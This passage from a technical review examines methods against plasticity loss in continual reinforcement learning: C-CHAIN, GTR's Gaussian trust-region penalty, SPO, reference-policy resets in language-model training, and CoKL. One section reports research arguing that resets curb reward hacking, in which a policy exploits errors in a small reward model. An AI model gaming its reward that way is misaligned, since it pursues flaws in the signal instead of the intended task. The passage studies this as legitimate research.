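C-CHAIN even beat PPO with resets in all 16 games. Tang and colleagues explain that an agent can lose plasticity within a single level, which resets between levels do not prevent. But C-CHAIN may also have carried useful skills from one level to the next, or it may simply be a better version of PPO, as it was on some fixed tasks. An agent that used both resets and CHAIN would help separate these explanations, but Tang and colleagues did not include one.

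Their experiments with simulated robots make the question more pressing. The robots learned a sequence of skills such as standing, walking and running, with 12 seeds per method.

| Robot | Plain PPO | PPO with resets | C-CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 305 | 396 | 473 |
| Quadruped | 250 | 235 | 315 |
| Dog | 130 | 137 | 174 |

Plain PPO did about as well as PPO with resets on the quadruped and the dog, so it apparently lost little plasticity on either. C-CHAIN still raised the average score by 26% on the quadruped and 34% on the dog. The quadruped result is uncertain, but the dog's improvement is about four times its standard error. C-CHAIN therefore probably has benefits besides preserving plasticity.

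C-CHAIN did poorly on a purer test of plasticity, in which a network had to learn new random labels for handwritten digits. Over three seeds, it raised average accuracy from 15% to 25%, but L2 Init reached 86%. C-CHAIN also trailed L2 Init and weight clipping when the researchers shuffled the pixels instead of the labels. They suggest that this is because churn accumulates more in reinforcement learning, and because these simple tasks have good solutions close to the initial weights.

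In a separate test, Nisioti and colleagues compared PPO, C-CHAIN, TRAC, ReDo (which reinitialises dormant units) and a population-based version of PPO with two evolutionary algorithms. They scored each method by its return at the end of each task minus what it later forgot. Evolution strategies, which repeatedly move a network towards its better-performing random variations, did significantly better than every reinforcement learning method in eight of 18 settings, and no reinforcement learning method won in any setting. C-CHAIN, TRAC and ReDo restored some of PPO's plasticity but made it forget more. C-CHAIN reduces churn on reference states drawn from the latest rollout, so it does not directly protect behaviour on earlier tasks.

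### Evidence that the kernel is involved

Tang and colleagues also tracked the kernel in the ProcGen game Starpilot. With plain PPO, the kernel's rank fell and its off-diagonal entries grew. C-CHAIN kept the rank high and those entries small, and TRAC's results were in between.

This fits their account, but they did not measure the kernel in their theory. They divided each rollout into 100 minibatches, computed the gradient of PPO's objective on each, and took inner products between these gradients, which depend on the estimated advantages and on clipping as well as on the network's outputs. C-CHAIN also shrank the diagonal entries, which are the gradients' squared lengths, so some of the fall in the off-diagonal entries may reflect shorter gradients rather than less similar ones. The rank is better evidence, because shrinking all gradients equally would not change it.

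An ablation of C-CHAIN on two ProcGen games split the penalty's gradient into a part parallel to PPO's gradient and a part orthogonal to it. Each part helped on its own, the orthogonal part helped more, and using both worked best. C-CHAIN therefore does more than change PPO's step size. However, the orthogonal part contains every change of direction, so this result does not show that the improvement comes from decorrelating gradients.

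### How CHAIN differs from clipping and PFO

The three methods limit different changes, and each measures them from a different reference point.

| Method | What it limits | Where | Measured from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's clip | Incentive to change the sampled action's probability further | Current minibatch | Start of the batch |
| PFO | Change in pre-activations | Current minibatch | Start of the batch |
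| CHAIN with PPO | Change in action probabilities | A second minibatch from the same rollout | One gradient step earlier |

Wu and colleagues describe churn reduction as suppressing the kernel's off-diagonal entries, and PFO as indirectly protecting the kernel's rank. CHAIN lets the features change as long as the outputs stay similar. Its reference point moves with every gradient step, so it slows the policy's drift within a batch but does not cap the total.

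CHAIN needs more computation than PFO, which reuses the training states. Tang and Berseth estimate that the second batch doubles the effective batch size, but report that training took about as long in practice. CHAIN also runs a forward pass through the earlier copy. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the policy's gradient steps need about 2.3 times as much computation. This matters less when the simulator takes up most of the training time. Tang and colleagues tried reference batches two, four and eight times larger, but these did not consistently help.

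*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* changes the training loss, whereas *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* addresses the same suspected problem by changing the network. The network's layers mix a fixed pathway with a trainable one, in proportions that depend on the input.

### Less churn, less generalisation?

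CHAIN penalises helpful side effects as well as harmful ones. If the gradients of two states have length 1 and an inner product of 0.9, an update that raises the output in the first state by 0.1 also raises it in the second by 0.09. If the penalty then lowers the second output by 0.05, it also lowers the first by 0.045. When both outputs needed to rise, the penalty has slowed learning in both states.

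Some churn seems helpful. Tang and Berseth found that in TD3 and SAC, policy churn tended to move actions in the reference states towards ones the critic valued more highly. They caution that this improvement could be illusory, because the critic's estimates churn too. They list the effect of churn on generalisation as an open problem.

In the MountainCar sequence, C-CHAIN learned slowly at first but improved steadily, while plain PPO learned faster and then collapsed. Tang and colleagues suggest that reducing churn may have slowed the spread of useful exploratory behaviour to other states. The ProcGen scores do not establish whether reducing churn hinders useful generalisation, since they come from the levels used for training. Testing agents with and without CHAIN on unseen levels would be more informative.

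Churn can also help an agent explore. Schaul and colleagues trained Double DQN without random actions after an initial phase, and it still did well in many Atari games because its preferred actions kept changing. They then reduced this churn by selecting actions with an older copy of the network that was updated only every 120,000 frames. This sometimes lowered the score even with random actions, and performance collapsed in most games without random actions.

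However, exploration needed much less churn than Double DQN produced. Refreshing the acting network only about every 1,000 gradient steps preserved most of the benefit, so it may be possible to reduce churn considerably before exploration suffers. PPO should depend less on churn because it also explores by sampling its actions at random, but this helps less as its exploration noise shrinks.

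## Changing the shape of the penalty so that the policy can move far

A trust region keeps each new policy close to the old one, which could be a handicap when a new task calls for very different behaviour. Gaussian Trust Region Policy Optimization (GTR) therefore uses a penalty that resists moderate changes in an action's probability but barely resists very large ones. In its developers' tests on changing tasks, GTR did better than PPO and other trust-region methods. However, those tests did not measure plasticity and do not establish that the shape of the penalty caused the improvement.

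### How a limit can trap a policy

*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where PPO's clip drives a policy away from the best action. An agent chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50, starting with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In the paper's simplified version of PPO, each update samples one action and multiplies its probability by 1.2 if the reward is positive or by 0.8 if it is negative. The other two probabilities then change by equal amounts to keep the total at 1.

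The agent picks the second-best action 60% of the time. Each time, that action's probability rises by 0.12 and the best action's falls by 0.06. The agent picks the best action 20% of the time, which raises that action's probability by 0.04. On average, the probability of the best action falls from 0.2 to 0.176 after one update and to about 0.001 after six. In repeated trials of this problem and a similar one with continuous actions, about 30% of the policies became trapped. Wang and colleagues propose widening the clip range for unlikely actions, as far as a KL limit allows.

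The trap should be weaker in real PPO. The simplified update depends on whether the reward is positive, but PPO uses the advantage, which compares an action's reward with the policy's average reward. Once the agent has learned to avoid the action with reward −50, its average reward lies between 0.5 and 1. The second-best action then has a negative advantage, so PPO with an accurate critic would make it less likely.

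A limit on each update also does not keep a policy close to where it started for long, because the reference policy changes with every batch. The limit therefore blocks adaptation mainly when the intermediate policies perform worse than the old one, or when the agent rarely tries the actions that would lead to the new behaviour.

### PPO on three Starpilot levels

*Local Guidance, Global Impact*, by Bingxu Liu, Jiashun Liu and colleagues, introduces GTR after an experiment on Starpilot, a spaceship game from ProcGen. In *Fast TRAC*, which partly inspired the experiment, Muppidi, Zhang and Yang (2024) gave PPO agents a new level every 2 million steps and saw their rewards decline. In the Starpilot experiment, one PPO agent trained on three levels in order of increasing difficulty, and separate new agents trained on each level alone.

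The continuing agent learned the first level as quickly as the new agents did, but its performance collapsed when the level changed. The later levels were not simply too hard, since the new agents used the same kind of network and solved every level.

The researchers then tried to refresh the network with shrink and perturb, which scales the weights down and adds random noise. The agent did better on the first level but still collapsed afterwards. They concluded that a lack of network capacity was not the main cause.

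This result suggests that injecting fresh weights does not always cure the collapse. It is much weaker evidence that training had not damaged the network, because other remedies that act on weights work in similar settings. Muppidi and colleagues raised PPO's cumulative reward on Starpilot from 340,000 to 1,250,000 with TRAC, an optimiser that keeps the weights near their initial values. Juliani and Ash found that shrink and perturb itself helped PPO on CoinRun, another ProcGen game. Their more effective version mixed in one millionth of newly drawn weights after every gradient step, while the other replaced half of each weight between rounds. The strength and timing of the perturbation therefore matter, but the GTR researchers do not report either.

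They also did not count dead units, restart Adam or train saved copies of the network on new targets, any of which would have tested the network more directly. By the usual definition, an agent that learns a level less well than a new agent does has lost plasticity, unless something other than its network or optimiser is responsible. For example, the policy may have stopped exploring.

To test whether the clip was holding the policy back, the researchers then widened the clip range, either from the start or gradually during training. The agent collapsed in both cases.

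The policy was already moving a lot. Its probability ratios fluctuated rapidly before the collapse, and its gradients were still substantial. After the level changed, its updates were larger than the baseline's. This is evidence against the original objection to trust regions, since the agent seems to have moved too erratically rather than too little.

The researchers call these updates "directionally inefficient". They argue that a KL penalty contains the Fisher matrix's information about which weight changes alter the policy most, and that PPO's clip does not. But the experiment does not separate this explanation from two others. The erratic updates could also come from Adam's running averages being out of date after a task change, or from the collapsed features that Moalla and colleagues found in PPO.

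### Penalties that keep growing

If the updates are too erratic, a penalty on policy change might steady them. The GTR paper adds two such penalties to PPO, one based on the KL divergence and the other on the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence. The second is the average of $\frac{1}{2}(r-1)^2$ over the old policy's actions, where $r$ is the probability ratio. Both penalties improved PPO on a longer Starpilot sequence that ran from level 1 to level 10.

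Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) builds a quadratic penalty into the main objective. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, replaced PPO's clipped term with

$$r\hat A - \frac{|\hat A|}{2\epsilon}(r-1)^2.$$

This expression is highest at $r = 1+\epsilon$ when the advantage is positive and at $r = 1-\epsilon$ when it is negative. If a ratio moves past the maximum, the gradient brings it back, unlike in PPO.

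Xie and colleagues motivated SPO with a bound based on total variation distance, which is half the average of $|r-1|$. They proved that limiting this distance can allow every policy that a matching KL limit allows, and more. A larger set of policies may contain a better one, but the proof does not show that noisy gradient steps will find it.

The penalty limited how far the ratios moved from 1. Xie and colleagues trained PPO and SPO on six simulated robotics tasks with five seeds each, using policy networks with three or seven layers. They measured the highest batch average of $|r-1|$ during training.

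| Policy network | Method | Range of highest batch averages of $\lvert r-1\rvert$ | Tasks with the better return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | PPO | 0.16 to 3,690 | 3 of 6 |
| 3 layers | SPO | 0.07 to 0.18 | 3 of 6 |
| 7 layers | PPO | 113 to 4,019 | 0 of 6 |
| 7 layers | SPO | 0.16 to 0.19 | 6 of 6 |

With a three-layer network, PPO's ratios got out of control on only two tasks, and SPO did better on both. PPO did better on three of the other four, so SPO's stricter penalty may slow learning when PPO is already stable. The deeper network made PPO unstable on all six tasks. On one of them, PPO's average return was 614 and SPO's was 4,770.

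These tasks never changed, so the results concern stability more than plasticity. The results also illustrate the problem that GTR is supposed to avoid, which is that SPO's penalty keeps growing as the policy moves away from the old one, even if the new behaviour is better.

### A penalty that levels off

GTR keeps the penalty but makes it level off. To derive it, let $f(r)$ be the penalty for one sample. The gradient of the ratio is $r$ times the gradient of the action's log-probability, so the gradient of the penalty is

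$$\nabla_\theta f(r) = \lambda(r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad \lambda(r) = r f'(r).$$

The multiplier $\lambda(r)$ says how hard the penalty pushes the log-probability back. We can therefore choose the push first and recover the penalty by integrating:

$$f(r) = \int \frac{\lambda(r)}{r}\,dr.$$

| Penalty | Multiplier $\lambda(r)$ | Penalty $f(r)$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of the new policy from the old | $r\log r$ | $r\log r - r + 1$ |
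| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $r(r-1)$ | $\frac12 (r-1)^2$ |
| GTR | $r(r-1)\,e^{-(r-1)^2}$ | $\frac12\left(1-e^{-(r-1)^2}\right)$ |

The multiplier is meant to meet four conditions. It should vanish when an action's probability approaches zero, when the policy has not changed, and when the ratio becomes very large. At the edge of the trust region, $r = 1\pm\epsilon$, the slope $f'(r)$ should be about $\pm\epsilon$. The $\chi^2$ penalty meets every condition except the one for very large ratios, and so does the KL penalty to a good approximation, so only that condition distinguishes GTR from them. It does not require a Gaussian, because many other functions also level off.

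The next table compares GTR's penalty with the quadratic one. The slopes are with respect to the ratio.

| Ratio $r$ | GTR penalty | GTR slope | Quadratic penalty | Quadratic slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.020 | 0.19 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 1.7 | 0.194 | 0.43 | 0.245 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.37 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.49994 | 0.0004 | 4.500 | 3.00 |

GTR's penalty keeps rising as the ratio moves away from 1, but it never exceeds one half. Its slope rises until the ratio reaches about 1.71 and then falls towards zero, so each further increase in the ratio adds less to the penalty than the one before. The term "non-monotonic" in the GTR paper describes this slope.

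### What the clip does to the penalty

GTR adds this penalty to PPO's clipped objective, which for one sample becomes

$$\min\left(r\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A\right) - \frac{\eta}{2}\left(1-e^{-(r-1)^2}\right).$$

In the control tasks, the coefficient is $\eta = |\hat A|/\epsilon$, as in SPO. The table below shows the resulting slope of each objective for a sample with an advantage of 1 and a clip range of 0.2. The update raises the ratio when the slope is positive and lowers it when the slope is negative.

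| Ratio $r$ | PPO | SPO | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.7 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| 2 | 0 | −4 | −1.8 |
| 4 | 0 | −14 | −0.002 |

GTR and SPO are almost the same inside the clip range, and both pull the policy back strongly at a ratio of 1.7. They differ greatly only at much larger ratios, where SPO's pull becomes extreme and GTR behaves like ordinary PPO.

GTR is described as allowing sustained updates with high advantages, but its formula only partly supports this. The penalty coefficient grows in proportion to the advantage, so better actions are penalized more strongly. Past a ratio of 1.2, the clip also removes any gain in the objective from raising the action's probability further. A sample can reach a ratio of 4 only through momentum, a large step or updates on other samples. GTR then leaves it there, whether the change was useful or accidental.

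The clip is still necessary. Without it, the penalty's slope would fall below the advantage once the ratio passed about 2.4, and the gradient would push the ratio up without limit.

Colletti and Holzinger, who showed that the clip is equivalent to a KL penalty, suggest designing new objectives by changing how the penalty's strength jumps at the edge of the clip range. *GIPO* (2026) replaces the clip with a Gaussian weight that shrinks as the logarithm of the ratio moves away from zero, so that old data with extreme ratios have less influence on learning. GTR's Gaussian instead weakens the pull back towards the old policy.

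### Recent policies as the reference

The policy that collected a batch becomes a less relevant reference with each epoch. GTR therefore saves the policy at successive epochs and averages the penalties measured from all of them. If $\mu$ is the policy that collected the data and $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ are the saved policies, starting with $\pi_1=\mu$, the penalty for one sample is

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K \frac{\pi_i}{\mu}\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_i}\right),$$

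where $f$ is the GTR penalty derived above and each policy stands for the probability it gives the sampled action. The factor $\pi_i/\mu$ corrects for the fact that $\mu$, rather than $\pi_i$, chose the actions.

Suppose an action had a probability of 0.25 under the original policy that collected the batch, 0.30 and 0.36 under the next two saved policies, and 0.40 under the current policy. The current policy's ratio to the original policy is 1.6, which gives a penalty of 0.151. Its ratios to the two later policies are 1.33 and 1.11, which give penalties of 0.053 and 0.006. After the correction, the average of the three penalties is 0.074, about half the penalty from the original policy alone.

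The mixture thus lets the policy move further over many epochs, provided that it moves gradually. The clip still measures change from $\mu$.

### Results on changing robot tasks

The researchers compared GTR with PPO, SPO and PPO with a KL penalty. They tuned each method and averaged the results over three seeds. Every method used the SimBa architecture, which includes layer normalisation. The learning rate stayed constant, and each task lasted a million steps.

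| Benchmark | Sequence of tasks |
|---|---|
| Walker | Stand, walk, run |
| Dog | Stand, walk, run, trot, for two cycles |
| MuJoCo | HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant, Humanoid, for three cycles |
| MuJoCo reversed | Humanoid, Ant, Walker, HalfCheetah, for three cycles |

GTR did best on all four. On Walker and Dog, its peak performance was up to 25% higher than strong baselines', and its return rose faster after each change of task. On the MuJoCo sequences, it led in every cycle, and its scores on most tasks went on to exceed their previous best. The four MuJoCo robots have different sensors and joints, so each had its own input layers and actor output layer, but they all shared the layers in between.

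The agents improved over repeated cycles, so they could still learn, at least over 12 million steps. But this improvement doesn't measure how much plasticity they kept, because the researchers did not train a new agent on each task for comparison. An agent could improve on every visit and still learn more slowly than a new one, and some of its improvement could come from skills it had retained.

GTR's policies had higher entropy than the others on Walker and Dog. The researchers suggest that GTR preserves exploration, so exploration noise may explain much of its benefit. The entropy of a Gaussian policy depends only on its noise level $\sigma$, and halving $\sigma$ lowers the entropy by about 0.69 for each joint. These agents learned $\sigma$ during training and had no entropy bonus to keep it from shrinking.

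Grieco and colleagues made one agent's $\sigma$ follow another's, and it would help to repeat this experiment with plain PPO copying GTR's $\sigma$. If PPO then matched GTR, the shape of the penalty would matter mainly through its effect on exploration noise.

### A billion steps of Craftax

Craftax is a game inspired by Minecraft in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Its rules stay the same, but the agent meets new situations as it acquires skills. The agents trained for a billion steps, using SimBa or a recurrent network with layer normalisation. Each batch had 65,536 steps, so the reference policy moved about 15,000 times.

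With the recurrent network, the researchers identified opening chests as an important milestone. Agents mostly mined before mastering it, and afterwards could collect enough resources to fight stronger monsters. PPO learned to open chests early but kept mostly mining. SPO never made the transition. GTR learned the skill slightly later than PPO, then changed its behaviour quickly and finished with the highest return.

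This is the experiment that best fits the claim that GTR helps an agent adopt a very different behaviour. SPO's failure also fits, because its penalty is much harsher on large probability ratios. But opening chests cannot be enough on its own, since PPO learned to do so first. The researchers inferred the rest of the change from the agents' behaviour and did not test whether large ratios caused it. Over 15,000 batches, SPO could also have moved far from its initial policy in small steps.

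Two further tests suggest that GTR is robust. With SimBa, GTR remained stable when the number of epochs per batch was raised from 4 to 12, and it learned to open chests sooner and reached higher returns. Widening the clip range of the recurrent agent slowed GTR down but didn't change its final performance, while PPO got worse. Clipping is PPO's only restraint, so a wider range leaves it less constrained, whereas GTR still has its penalty. SPO or a KL penalty might therefore offer similar protection.

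### A small language model

The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a simplified version of PPO that estimates advantages by comparing several answers to the same question. Training lasted 500 steps and used each batch twice. GRPO with GTR improved the model more than GRPO alone on all four test sets: MATH-500, OlympiadBench, MinervaMath and AMC 2023.

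The score was pass@4, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of four answers is correct. A model can raise this score by giving more varied answers, even if each answer is no more likely to be right. If GTR keeps entropy higher in language models, as it did on the robots, the added variety could explain part of the gain.

All the training problems came from a single collection. The researchers argue that this kind of training is implicitly continual because each batch contains different problems, but training on any large, varied dataset would be continual by this standard. The result is therefore better evidence of faster or more diverse learning than of preserved plasticity. The researchers say they lacked the computing power to test larger models or longer training runs.

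### Conflicting results for KL penalties

The case for the shape of GTR's penalty depends on ordinary divergence penalties falling short, and results conflict on whether they do. Mild KL and $\chi^2$ penalties improved PPO on Starpilot levels 1 to 10, but in a later ProcGen test, PPO collapsed at every KL setting. Every variant outperformed plain PPO in an additional Starpilot experiment with a convolutional network, and also when a simulated robot arm repeatedly learned to open and close a door and a tap.

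These results can all be true, because a penalty can delay a collapse and raise the average return without preventing the collapse. The outcome also depends on how strong the penalty is and whether it scales with the advantage.

Another possible reason is the way a program estimates the KL divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), which examines KL penalties in language-model training, notes that programs approximate the divergence from samples and that early work did not systematically study how the choice of estimator affects the outcome. Two common formulas for a single sample are

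$$-\log r \qquad \text{and} \qquad r - 1 - \log r.$$

Both penalties average to the KL divergence of the old policy from the new one, but they affect individual samples differently. The first has a multiplier of −1 however far the policy has moved, so it pushes up the log-probability of every sampled action even when the policy has not changed, and these pushes cancel only on average. The second has a multiplier of $r-1$, which is zero when $r=1$ and grows with the deviation. With few samples per state, the first adds much more noise near the old policy, so two experiments with the same KL strength could turn out differently depending on which penalty they use.

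If a well-implemented KL penalty can prevent the collapse, PPO needed a stronger constraint on its updates, and the levelling off of GTR's penalty may add little. The case for a different shape is much stronger if no KL penalty can prevent it. A fair comparison would use the same levels, network and advantage-weighted coefficient for every penalty.

GTR's advantage over the other methods is unlikely to be luck alone. If GTR, PPO and SPO were equally good, GTR would come first on all four robot benchmarks and Craftax by chance about once in 243 attempts. But three seeds are too few to measure the size of the advantage reliably, and differences in tuning could favour the same method on every benchmark.

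GTR also differs from SPO in that it keeps the clip, uses a penalty that levels off, and measures change from several recent policies. The tests of clip range and KL strength do not separate the effects of these differences. The researchers say that the design rests mainly on empirical observations and intuition, and that a full theory is still missing.

The shared network also limits the conclusions. The researchers used networks with layer normalisation in most experiments so that network problems would not obscure the effect of the penalty. This makes the comparison between penalties cleaner, but it means that GTR's results come mostly from networks that already had some protection against plasticity loss. The robot-arm test used an unnormalised network, but the researchers regard that test as relatively easy.

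Logging the share of samples with ratios above 1.7 while GTR trains would help settle whether the shape of its penalty matters. Below 1.7, the penalty is nearly quadratic, so if almost no samples exceed that ratio, the penalty's levelling off can have little direct effect. If many do, one could replace the Gaussian penalty with a quadratic one, keep the clip and the mixture of references, and test whether the agent still adapts.

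## Resetting the reference policy when training language models

Reinforcement learning for language models often restricts each update, as in PPO, and also penalises the model's total distance from a fixed earlier model, called the reference policy. This penalty can increasingly hinder long training runs, and replacing the reference policy with a more recent version of the model has helped stalled runs improve again. This is weak evidence of restored plasticity, because the reset leaves the weights of the model being trained unchanged. Language models can lose plasticity, but the clearest evidence comes from pretraining on text, where the measured decline is small.

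### A moving reference and a fixed one

A language model is a policy that chooses text. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats each prompt as a state and each complete response as a single action. The reward can come from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model trained on human preferences.

In GRPO, which GTR's developers also used in their language-model test, a response's advantage is its reward minus the average for its group of responses to the same prompt, divided by the group's standard deviation. With a KL penalty, the policy maximises

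$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The clip's reference is the policy that generated the batch, while the penalty's reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model from which reinforcement learning began, and it stays fixed. The penalty is meant to stop the model from forgetting old skills or exploiting errors in the reward.

Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, and each of 46 updates raises the logarithm of its odds of success by 0.2. Each update moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most about 0.005. By the end, the model solves the problem 99% of the time and its divergence from the starting model is 4.5. The clip may allow each update, but the penalty for diverging from the fixed starting model has grown to $4.5\beta$.

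The penalty also limits how far the model can improve. If a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) showed in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if each round of training reaches its optimum and the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next, the optimum after $k$ rounds is the same as with a single fixed penalty of strength $\beta/k$. The table applies this to the 1% problem with $\beta = 0.5$.

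| Rounds of training | Chance of success at the optimum | Fixed penalty with the same optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.125 |

### Resetting the reference and the optimiser together

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes eight successive training runs at NVIDIA, which took about 16,000 GPU-hours. The researchers started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained it on maths, programming, science and logic puzzles, adding instruction-following later. They set the penalty's strength $\beta$ to only 0.0001.

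When they extended the first run with the same settings, the validation score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. At other times, scores levelled off while the KL divergence from the reference suddenly rose. In both cases they used what they call a hard reset, replacing the reference policy with a recent snapshot of the model in training and clearing the optimiser's running averages before continuing. Unlike the weight resets used with control agents, this keeps everything the network has learned.

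The second run is the most informative, because it followed a hard reset and otherwise used the same set-up as the first. Validation scores improved again. Later resets came with other changes, such as more responses per prompt, so their effects are harder to isolate.

The NVIDIA researchers explain that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates. With $\beta = 0.0001$, this is doubtful. Let $u$ be a response's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. They estimate the divergence as $u - \log u - 1$, whose gradient is

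$$(1-u)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.$$

If training has made a response ten times as likely, $u$ is 0.1 and the penalty pushes its log-probability down with a strength of 0.00009, whereas advantages are typically around 1. The penalty can offset an advantage of −1 only if the response is about 10,000 times as likely under the reference as under the current policy. Such responses are rare, though a few could cause a spike in the estimated divergence. Comparing the sizes of the two loss terms is also misleading, because advantages average to zero within each group, which keeps GRPO's loss near zero even when its gradient is large. The penalty might still matter late in training, when gradients from different responses mostly cancel and its weak but steady pull remains.

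Adam's outdated averages are another possible cause. The researchers always reset the reference and the optimiser together, and their ablations cover sampling temperature, clip range, prompt filtering and ways to preserve entropy, but not either reset alone. To separate the two effects, one could take four copies of a stalled model and reset only the reference in the first, only the optimiser in the second, both in the third and neither in the fourth.

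The resets left the model's weights unchanged, and the model then improved on the same tasks. Whichever reset mattered, the weights must therefore still have been able to learn, so the stall was probably not mainly a loss of plasticity in the network.

### Resets against a weaker penalty

If resets worked only by loosening the penalty, a smaller $\beta$ would do just as well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts. They used a small reward model for training and a larger one in place of human judges for evaluation. They reset the reference policy every 200 steps and do not mention resetting the optimiser. The table gives the share of the trained models' summaries that the larger reward model preferred to the dataset's summaries.

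| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On Pythia 1B, no fixed value of $\beta$ worked as well as resetting the reference policy. Lowering it to $\beta/k$ in round $k$ helped, but not as much as the resets did. This is good evidence that resets do more than weaken the penalty, and that they can help without clearing the optimiser.

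Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets reduce reward hacking, which is a different problem from plasticity loss. On their account, long rounds of training around each reference lead the policy to flatter regions of the loss surface, where the small reward model makes fewer errors for it to exploit. Resets do not seem to speed up learning. In runs whose theoretical optima should match after 1,200 steps, the training reward was similar with and without resets, but the larger model's score was much higher with them. The advantage depends on the task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets scored slightly higher than a fixed reference for one model size and lower for two.

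A moving reference can also make a policy change more slowly. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning and refreshes the reference at regular intervals, so that the model shortens its answers gradually instead of learning to stop before reasoning at all.

### A KL penalty on correct answers only

Each reset lets the model drift further from the original, which may cost it older skills. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the reference fixed and penalises fewer kinds of change. Let $Z$ be a model's probability of answering a prompt correctly, $\pi^+$ its distribution over correct responses alone, and $\pi^-$ its distribution over incorrect ones. The KL divergence of the current policy from the reference then splits into three parts:

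$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Z_{\text{ref}} \| Z_\theta) + Z_{\text{ref}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^+_{\text{ref}} \| \pi^+_\theta) + (1-Z_{\text{ref}})\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^-_{\text{ref}} \| \pi^-_\theta).$$

The first part penalises the model for becoming more accurate, and the last part penalises it for changing which mistakes it makes. The proposed method, Correctness-Conditioned KL Regularization (CoKL), penalises only $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^+_{\text{ref}} \| \pi^+_\theta)$, the change in how the model divides its probability among correct responses.

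Suppose the reference model solves a problem by method A 15% of the time and by method B 5% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. The table compares the penalties on two improved policies.

| New policy | Method A | Method B | Wrong | Full KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same balance of methods | 71.25% | 23.75% | 5% | 1.91 | 0 |
| Method B almost lost | 94% | 1% | 5% | 2.02 | 0.58 |

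The full penalty is nearly the same for both policies, although only the second has almost abandoned a working method.

Before training, the reference model answers a set of prompts, and a verifier selects the correct responses to save. During training, CoKL raises the probability of these saved responses and lowers that of the current model's own correct responses to the same prompts. These effects cancel on average when the two sets of responses have the same distribution. If the current model gets every response in a group wrong, CoKL only raises the probability of the saved responses, which helps the model recover.

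The paper proves that CoKL's best policy always answers correctly, whatever the value of $\beta$, while the full KL penalty $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$ leaves some probability on wrong answers. That probability shrinks as $\beta$ decreases. For a reference model that is right 20% of the time, the full penalty caps accuracy at about 40% when $\beta = 1$, but at 99.98% when $\beta = 0.1$. The proof assumes that training can change each response's probability independently, which is not true of a network with shared weights.

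To test CoKL, the researchers trained three Qwen3 models on maths and then on chat. They scaled the maths scores so that 100 means no forgetting and 0 means as much forgetting as training without a penalty causes. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score after chat training without a penalty. Each cell gives the maths score, then the chat score.

| Penalty | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
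|---|---|---|---|
| Full, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 68, 85 | 26, 102 | −340, 78 |
| Full, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$ | 71, 93 | 73, 98 | 45, 102 |
| Saved correct responses only | 74, 95 | 73, 98 | 43, 104 |
| CoKL | 72, 101 | 75, 101 | 46, 104 |

CoKL had the best average at every size, but its lead over the runner-up was only 1.4 to 2.4 points. Training on the saved correct responses alone gave most of the benefit. With the two larger models, most penalties already allowed almost as much chat learning as no penalty, so CoKL had little to restore. At 4B, it prevented less than half of the forgetting. The score of −340 may mean that the 4B model forgot little without a penalty, which would make the score very sensitive to small differences.

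CoKL needs a verifier and a store of correct responses, so it is harder to use for skills such as open-ended writing. It also cannot protect a solution that the reference model never produced when the store was built. The experiments cover one sequence of two tasks, and the chat score measures how much a model learned under the penalty, not how well it could learn afterwards. Training a saved copy of the model on a third task without the penalty would be a better test of plasticity.

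### Whether scale prevents plasticity loss

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured plasticity directly, but in ordinary text prediction. They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters excluding embeddings. The models learned English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times with fresh text.

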